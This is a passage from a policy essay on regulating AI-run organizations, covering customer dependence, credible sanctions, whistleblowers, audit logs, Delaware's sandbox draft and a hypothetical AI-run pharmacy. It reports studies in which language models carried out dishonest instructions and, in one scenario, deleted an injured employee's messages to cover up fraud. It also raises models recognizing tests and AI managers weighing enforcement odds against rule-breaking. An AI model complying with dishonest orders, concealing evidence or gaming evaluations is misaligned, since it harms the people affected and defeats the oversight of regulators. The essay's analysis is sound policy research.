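Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think this kind of worry misjudges how technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on the economy to take decades. According to a summary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, they argue that the pace of change depends on adoption, which in turn depends on money, infrastructure and people's ability to adapt. They believe people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs" (quoted in the online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*).

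For AI-run organizations, this would mean that courts, insurers, professional boards and legislators have time to learn. The record of platform companies gives the argument some support. New York failed to limit Uber in 2015 but succeeded in 2018, and cities surprised by the arrival of electric scooters soon regulated them.

A single company can still grow quickly when adoption across the economy is slow. The scooter companies spread within about a year, and gradual change in the national economy would not have reassured an official in one of their cities. Kulveit and colleagues also assume slow change. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do, and decades of gradual adoption would give people more time to become dependent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that a change can begin gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

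The claim that institutions adapt is harder to answer, since they often do. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), they tend to adapt by fitting new things into old categories. American authorities treat bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for trading rules, and they sometimes treat other digital assets as securities. An AI-run clinic might similarly be a company to one office, a medical provider to another and a software product to a third, with nobody responsible for the whole. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. But an owner facing a lawsuit could then try to shift blame to the AI by arguing that it was a separate actor.

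Adaptation also depends on officials being free to change the rules, and a loyal constituency can stop them. The tobacco industry delayed adaptation for decades. So the sceptics' reply works best where customers' support is weak or divided, and is less reassuring where support is strong, which is the case that matters here. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also no reason to leave an unsafe AI-run service alone. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws about the harms that AI causes now.

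### Four questions to ask about support

These arguments suggest some questions that an official or voter could ask about a campaign to save an AI-run organization, though nobody has tried them on a real case.

Support from people who could go elsewhere is good evidence that they value the service, while support from people who can't leave mainly shows how much a closure would hurt them. That harm matters, and the kratom users deserved a hearing because they believed they had no alternative, but it is little evidence that an organization treats its supporters well. It also matters whether the organization itself keeps people from leaving, as when a pharmacy refuses to hand over a patient's records, or whether they depend on it for another reason, such as needing a rare medicine. In the votes-at-stake formula, a constituency is strongest when its members have nowhere else to go, so officials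 will feel the most pressure from the people whose loyalty is the weakest evidence that the organization serves them well.

One test of such support is whether the supporters know who benefits. Barry and Pollman borrow a story about Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported American laws against selling liquor on Sundays. The Baptists opposed drinking, while the bootleggers sold liquor illegally and wanted less competition. The Baptists made the cause respectable, and the bootleggers profited. In this account, Uber and Airbnb did well by finding their own Baptists among drivers, riders and hosts. Supporters of an AI-run organization should be able to find out who owns it, who takes the profit and whether anyone can overrule the AI system. Otherwise, they may be defending an arrangement they would dislike.

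Whether such support is a democratic check depends partly on whether supporters were told the truth. A supporter who thinks officials want to abolish a service, when they want to replace its manager, is not judging the actual proposal. TikTok's 2024 notification misled users in this way. Checking what supporters were told would be harder if an AI system had made its case in thousands of private conversations, each a little different, so officials would need to see a sample of them.

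If most of the damage falls on people who don't use the service, its customers can't consent for them, however free, informed and enthusiastic those customers are. Similarly, the people downstream of the polluting town had no part in its decision.

The same questions apply to the people who want the ban. Taxi owners had money at stake in New York, and a trade association can mislead its members as easily as an app can mislead its users.

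### A pharmacy accused of unsafe prescribing

In a hypothetical case, an AI-run pharmacy service has 200,000 patients in one state. Its AI manager sets prices, runs deliveries and assigns doctors to review patients' requests online. Hospitals report that some patients received sedatives on top of opioid painkillers, a combination that can stop breathing. The state's pharmacy board proposes to suspend the service's sedative prescriptions. The service messages its patients, and 10,000 of them write to the governor.

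About 160,000 patients live near another pharmacy and could switch to it within a week. The other 40,000 live in rural counties where the service is the only practical choice. If most of the letters come from those counties, they are strong evidence that the state must not cut off the supply. If the service also makes prescriptions slow and difficult to transfer, some patients who seem loyal stay only because leaving is hard.

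The service's owner is a subsidiary of another company, and a third of the profit comes from repeat sedative prescriptions. Patients were told neither fact. The message to them warned that the state was about to "take away your medicine", although the proposal leaves every other drug alone. Some of the 10,000 would probably have written anyway, but the governor can't tell how many.

The harm reaches people who never used the service, including anyone a sedated driver hits and anyone who buys pills that a patient resells. It also reaches patients, which is a harder problem because most of the patients who wrote letters came to no harm. Suppose the service injures one patient in 500 each year and an ordinary pharmacy injures one in 5,000, so that there are 400 injuries instead of 40. Among 10,000 letter writers, about 20 would have been injured at the higher rate and two at the lower rate,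 and people in hospital are unlikely to write in praise of their pharmacy. The governor would receive almost the same letters in both cases, because even a large number of honest, grateful patients have no way of knowing whether the prescribing is safe.

The letters are strong evidence that people need their medicine delivered, but very little evidence that the AI manager should keep control of sedatives. In an ordinary pharmacy, a pharmacist who saw the two prescriptions together could refuse to fill them, and the state would be right to ask who makes that check here.

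A few changes to the facts would reverse the judgment. Suppose the complaint came from a chain of rival pharmacies, and independent researchers using hospital records counted 45 injuries where they would expect 40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Suppose also that patients could transfer a prescription in a day, and that the service had described the proposal accurately and named its owner. The patients would then look much like Uber's early riders, and the board like a regulator protecting incumbents. An AI system running the pharmacy would not be a good reason to discount the patients' letters.

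The difficult case lies between these two, where the injury rate is high but some patients have taken the sedatives for years. Stopping the drugs abruptly can cause seizures, so an immediate ban could also injure people. Those patients know better than the board how hard it would be to find another doctor quickly, and a board that ignored them because the service had organized their letters would also be mistaken.

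## How would customer dependence change oversight?

A pharmacy board has less power to threaten a service's owner when closing the service would injure some of its patients, and the owner will know this. Regulators rely heavily on such threats because they see only a fraction of what companies do. Most companies follow most rules even when no inspector is present, partly because they expect trouble if someone finds out.

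### When closure stops being a believable threat

A sanction is credible if the organization expects officials to impose it. Suppose that obeying a safety rule would cost an AI-run organization 20, in any unit, and closure would cost it 100. If it expects closure with probability 0.5 after breaking the rule, the expected cost of breaking it is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the cost of obeying, so it obeys. Its customers then become so dependent on it that it puts the probability of closure at 0.05. The expected cost of breaking the rule drops to 5, which is less than the cost of obeying, even though the rule and the maximum penalty have not changed. With these costs, the organization obeys only while it thinks the probability of closure is above 0.2.

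To close an organization, officials must discover a violation and be willing to act on it. If they discover half of all violations and always close the offender, the probability of closure is the original 0.5. Customer dependence makes officials less willing to act, and the organization's lack of employees makes violations harder to discover. Moderate declines in both are enough to remove the deterrent. If officials discover 30% of violations and close the offender in 60% of those cases, the probability is 0.18.

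Few companies make this calculation explicitly. An AI manager might if its instructions lead it to weigh penalties against costs, since it could estimate the odds from published enforcement records, but that is an inference.

Prosecutors have found it hard to charge banks that the economy depends on. In 2012 HSBC avoided a trial by paying $1.9 billion to settle charges that it had let drug traffickers launder money. Three months later Eric Holder, the US attorney general, told senators that some banks had grown so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because the economy might suffer. A criminal case in 2002 had destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 American employees, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. HSBC's depositors did not have to lobby anyone, because officials could work out what a prosecution might do.

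Raising the penalty does not help if officials are already reluctant to impose it. A milder penalty that they would use may deter more. Suppose replacing the organization's manager would cost the owner 60, and officials would do it half the time. The expected cost of breaking the rule is then 30, which is more than the cost of obeying. Fines are milder too, but a company with limited liability cannot pay more than it has. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

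### What regulators learn from employees

Regulators often hear about wrongdoing from people who work for the wrongdoer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. One exception was Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In four out of five cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and where Beri and Baker could date it, it typically lasted about three years.

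The lists favor famous cases, large organizations and successful tips, so insiders may make up a different share of all whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for useful tips, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties through its whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers are particularly useful where companies police themselves, as AI companies largely do.

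Inspectors can also question employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the staff who would know about particular violations. If a company secretly used a large computer cluster, they would include the engineers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, anyone who disabled the monitoring, and the cluster's operators. Inspectors could interview them separately, so a cover story would have to hold up in every interview. In an AI-run organization, software might do most of these jobs, which would leave fewer people to interview.

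Barnett also recommends interviews and permanent on-site inspectors, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, even though the commission had inspectors stationed there.

Contractors and suppliers could report some violations by an AI-run organization. A courier might notice that one address receives far too many sedatives. But each sees only part of the business and may fear losing work. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation.

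### Who can refuse

Employees can also refuse to do what they are asked. US rules make pharmacists share responsibility with the prescribing doctor for controlled drugs, so a pharmacist who fills a plainly improper prescription risks losing their licence and career.

Language models seem more willing than people to carry out dishonest instructions. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which one person wrote instructions and another person or a language model carried them out. The task was to report die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 complied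 61% of the time. Newer models may behave better, and explicitly banning cheating in the prompt reduced it considerably.

People were also less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95% reported their die rolls honestly when they did it themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they instead set a machine's priority somewhere between accuracy and profit. An owner who tells an AI manager to raise profits is in a similar position, though a die-roll game is very different from running a company.

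Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a scenario closer to a workplace. He told 16 models to monitor staff messages at an invented trading firm, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. An employee who had discovered fraud wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive asked the model to delete the employee's messages. The models did so in 105 of 160 runs. Four models never deleted them, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs.

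That is a single, rather sensational scenario with no human comparison group, and some models may have recognized it as a test. The wide differences between models may be its most useful result for regulators, who could require an AI-run organization to use a model that refuses.

When a human manager breaks the law, prosecutors have someone to charge. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the head of an American peanut company, to 28 years in prison for shipping food he knew might carry salmonella. If an AI manager had made the same decision, prosecutors would have had to prove the owner knew about it or ordered it.

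### What logs and audits can replace

Supporters of AI-run companies argue that software leaves better evidence than people do. According to a Fortune article (2026) supporting Delaware's proposal, a legal identity would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill defines records to include all of an agent's inputs and outputs. A participant would have to keep the records of its trial for at least two years after leaving the sandbox and show them to the state on request. No human manager has to document decisions so fully. If the records were accurate, an investigator could see exactly what information an AI manager had when it approved a prescription.

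Investigators could also test an AI manager in ways no employee would tolerate. A pharmacy board could give a copy of the system 1,000 invented cases of patients who already take opioids and count how often it approves a sedative. The result would be useless if the system recognized the test, and it would no longer apply once the owner changed the system.

Inspectors have to read many logged decisions to have a good chance of finding a rare violation. If one decision in 1,000 breaks a rule, an inspector who reads 500 at random has about a 39% chance of finding a violation, and one who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the manager did not leave the bad decisions out of the log. Inspectors therefore also need records that the manager cannot alter, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and customers' own copies. An outside company could also hold a log that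 allows additions but not deletions. Google's Chrome browser already relies on public logs of this kind to check websites' security certificates.

Auditors can miss false records, even when the records are complete. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about ten years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. One of Wirecard's lawyers, Pav Gill, had already given documents to the *Financial Times*. Logs and audits could replace much of what employees remember, but employees like Gill can look beyond the scope set by an auditor's engagement letter.

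*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle because nobody can write rules in advance for every kind of wrongdoing. But an AI system that reports its owner without permission has also escaped its owner's control. Rivasseau points out that one set of safety tests checks whether a model will secretly report crimes to the authorities but doesn't specify whether it should. Agents would also raise false alarms. One that makes 10,000 decisions a day and wrongly suspects a crime in one of every 1,000 would file ten false reports a day. It would be safer to give the agent a reporting channel that the owner knows about from the start, with a person to sort the reports.

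### Acting before a service is large

Officials have the most freedom before many people depend on a service. Drug approval is the best-known model for acting at that stage. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. The manufacturer was impatient, but no large group of American patients already relied on the drug. Requiring approval also delays useful medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter American rules had more than halved the number of new ones, though others attributed part of the fall to different causes.

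Officials could require approval only for AI-run organizations above a certain size. The European Union's Digital Services Act already sets some duties by size, requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo a yearly independent audit.

Delaware's draft would require approval from the start. The Secretary of State would have ten business days to review an application and consult other agencies. The sandbox committee would normally have 30 days from filing to decide, with one 30-day extension allowed. An agency could veto any exemption from its own rules. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration usually takes at least ten months to review a new drug. A short review costs applicants less but leaves little time to judge an unfamiliar AI manager.

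A limit on growth is a milder measure that can also work as a punishment. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed was able to keep the limit until June 2025 because existing customers lost nothing they already had. Meanwhile, the bank's rivals grew. Some people probably paid more for a loan as a result, or didn't get one.

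A regulator could similarly stop an AI-run service from taking new customers during an investigation. This would hold N steady in the votes-at-stake formula, but it would not address existing customers' dependence on the service.

### Making it easier to leave

Data portability lets customers take their records to a competitor, which raises r, the share who could replace the service. Since 2013 a British scheme has let people move a bank account, with its regular payments, within seven working days. Only about a million accounts a year move, out of tens of millions. Officials considering a closure need to know how many customers could leave, and the number who have left is a poor guide to that.

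Firms that run on someone else's software may gain more from a right to switch suppliers. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider must let business customers switch after no more than two months' notice, and the Act is due to ban switching charges in January 2027. Such a right would put a few thousand small firms that used one AI-run supplier in a much stronger position.

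Interoperability goes further, because it lets customers of rival services deal with each other without switching providers. European law now requires WhatsApp to open its messaging to competitors. By the end of 2025 only two small apps had connected, and Signal and Threema had declined because they feared for their users' privacy. Neither kind of duty creates a substitute where none exists. In the pharmacy example, the 40,000 rural patients could have perfect copies of their prescriptions but no other pharmacy to take them to.

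A continuity plan deals with that gap by setting out who would serve the customers if the organization stopped. Large American banks have to write such plans, known as living wills. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest banks, which had to rewrite them. The plans are expensive to prepare, and nobody can be sure they would work in a crisis.

Delaware's draft requires a plan for winding down a trial, whether it ends on schedule, ends early by choice or is cut short by the state. The plan must explain how the participant would meet or transfer its obligations to customers. But nobody would have to rehearse the plan unless the committee added that condition.

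A shutdown rehearsal might mean running the business for two days without its AI manager. Customers would put up with some delays, and officials would learn how long people could cope. The organization would learn this too, and might change its estimate of whether officials would dare to close it.

### Changing who runs the service

A transfer of control removes the manager or owner while the service continues, as happened to TikTok. Bank regulators have the most practice at this. When Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, with about $307 billion in assets, the American authorities seized it and sold its business to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. Shareholders lost almost everything, but depositors lost nothing and the branches opened as usual the next morning.

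Britain has a similar procedure for energy suppliers, called special administration, which it first used in November 2021 when Bulb collapsed with more than 1.5 million customers. Administrators ran the company for 13 months before Octopus, a competitor, took over. Customers never lost their supply, but the government had to finance the company's energy purchases while prices were soaring. At one point official forecasters put the cost at £6.5 billion, though the government later recovered much of the money.

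Both takeovers depended on staff, such as the tellers at Washington Mutual and the people who answered Bulb's phones, who came to work the next day and kept doing the same jobs. An administrator who took over an AI-run organization with a dozen employees might find that nobody there knew how it set prices or chose suppliers. The administrator could then either keep the AI manager under supervision or bring in a human team that had never done the work. An administrator could prepare by keeping a simpler set of procedures ready, though service would be slower.

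A rented model is another weak point, because the administrator would control the company but not the AI system that runs it, and the supplier might cancel the contract once officials stepped in. In 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory there, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Domestic suppliers are easier to bind by law. Since 2020 British law has generally stopped suppliers from cancelling a contract just because the customer is insolvent, and legislators could extend that protection to a company under a transfer order.

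Customers attached to the AI system itself are the hardest case for oversight. People who mourned GPT-4o would not see a companion service with a new model as the same service. Officials could keep the model and change only who controls it, which would satisfy many of these customers but would not help if the model caused the harm.

Delaware's draft would make it harder to put an AIC under new management than to close it. The Secretary of State could dissolve an AIC but not install a new manager. A court could appoint a receiver only to wind the company up, although it could choose another remedy if someone asked it to dissolve the company. The company could also be dissolved if human administrators ran it without an AI agent for 30 days. These rules may not matter in a small trial with business customers, but they would be a poor model for a service that people needed.

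### Withdrawing in stages

Officials can also close a service gradually. British telephone companies planned to switch off the copper phone network by the end of 2025, and moved customers to internet calling in batches. Around 1.8 million people, many of them old or disabled, had emergency alarms connected to their phone lines. After some alarms failed, the companies paused compulsory transfers in December 2023 and later moved the deadline to January 2027. The staged approach exposed the problem while most lines still worked, but it also created a reason to delay the shutdown.

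A state could treat the pharmacy service the same way. It could bar new sedative patients at once, move the 160,000 people who live near another pharmacy, and then find doctors for the rest before ending their supply. Fewer patients would be at risk at each step. But the patients left until last would have the fewest alternatives, and the service would have months to organize them. Some would also come to harm while they waited.

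### A person who answers for the organization

Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important function, and they can fine that manager. In 2018 the British bank TSB locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved them to a new computer system. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not overseeing the system's supplier properly. Such fines are rare, and it is hard to show how much the rules have improved behavior. The rules also create extra work, as managers document everything to protect themselves.

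Abarca's case resembles that of a human who answers for an AI manager, since he bore the consequences when a system that others had built failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human who absorbs the blame for a machine a "moral crumple zone", and a named person who cannot overrule the AI system would be one. Checking every decision is also unrealistic, because at one minute each, 10,000 decisions a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The named person could more reasonably answer for the limits on what the system may do, for testing it, and for stopping it when something goes wrong.

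Delaware's draft requires less. The owner's human representative accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts but has no duty to supervise the AI agent. The owner does owe the company a duty of care.

### Do trials end on time?

A sandbox lets officials learn about a new kind of organization while it is small, but the organization's customers may lobby to keep it. Temporary laws sometimes become permanent. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times as companies lobbied for it, and made it permanent in 2015. But a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it.

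A programme can end even when many people benefit from it. From 2021 a federal programme took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, and 23 million of them enrolled. Its money ran out in 2024 and Congress did not renew it. Those households had plenty to lose, but renewal required new spending. Extending an AI sandbox would cost a state little and could bring in fees, so legislators would find it easier to approve.

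A closer comparison is the Drug Enforcement Administration's March 2020 exemption, which let doctors prescribe controlled drugs online without meeting the patient in person. When the agency proposed restoring most of the old rule in 2023, it received more than 38,000 comments, many from worried patients, and then repeatedly extended the exemption. The patients had good reason to worry, since some had no doctor nearby. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Done, an online clinic that grew quickly during the exemption, with illegally distributing the stimulant Adderall.

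In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began a two-year sandbox for legal services from companies that lawyers do not own, some of which use software to give advice. In 2021, before the original end date, the court extended the trial to seven years. No customer campaign seems to have been involved, and judges who liked the early results may simply have wanted more data.

Delaware's expiry clause would force the program's supporters to win a vote. Under the draft, an AIC must also disclose that its test is temporary and give the exact date it is expected to end before dealing with anyone. A participant that gives the state proper notice gets 60 days after that date to wind down, but one that doesn't must stop immediately. Customers would then suffer for the participant's mistake, and the sudden cutoff could prompt them to write to legislators.

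The people who run the trial may also want it to continue. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the sandbox, wrote the plan with Nay. Delaware also paid Nay's firm $10,000 for consulting in September 2026, Delaware Public Media reported. The Secretary of State, her two appointees and the governor's four appointees would be seven of the committee's ten voting members. Legislators would have non-voting seats, and customers would have no seats. The decision would be easier to trust with an evaluator who has no stake in the program and a final report due well before the vote.

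### What early limits cost

Early limits can protect established companies. Most American states require hospitals to prove a need before they build or expand, under laws that spread in the 1960s and 1970s to hold down costs. Competitors can usually object. Economists have found little evidence that these laws save money, and the Federal Trade Commission has argued that existing hospitals use them to keep rivals out. A pharmacy chain could use an approval process for AI-run pharmacies the same way.

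Limiting how many customers an AI-run service can have also hurts people who would have used it. Suppose a service would save each customer $100 a year, and a limit holds it to 50,000 customers for two years although 500,000 people want it. The other 450,000 miss out on $90 million in savings. Suppose also that, without the limit, the service might prove dangerous after it had become too hard to close, and would then do $1 billion of harm. If the limit would prevent that harm, it is worth its cost only when the chance of that outcome is above 9%. Nobody knows that chance for a new kind of organization, and a small trial is one of the few ways to learn it.

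People in Delaware disagree about delay. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies. Christopher Bruner, an academic critic of the plan, hopes officials will at least keep hazardous businesses out of the first trials.

The tools differ in how much they favor incumbents. Portability helps newcomers win customers who would otherwise be stuck with an older company. Approval requirements and growth limits fall hardest on newcomers, especially if they apply only to businesses with an AI manager. A rule for every pharmacy above a certain size, whether a human or an AI managed it, would be harder for a rival chain to exploit. But it would also bind the large human-run chains, whose thousands of employees could write to legislators against it.
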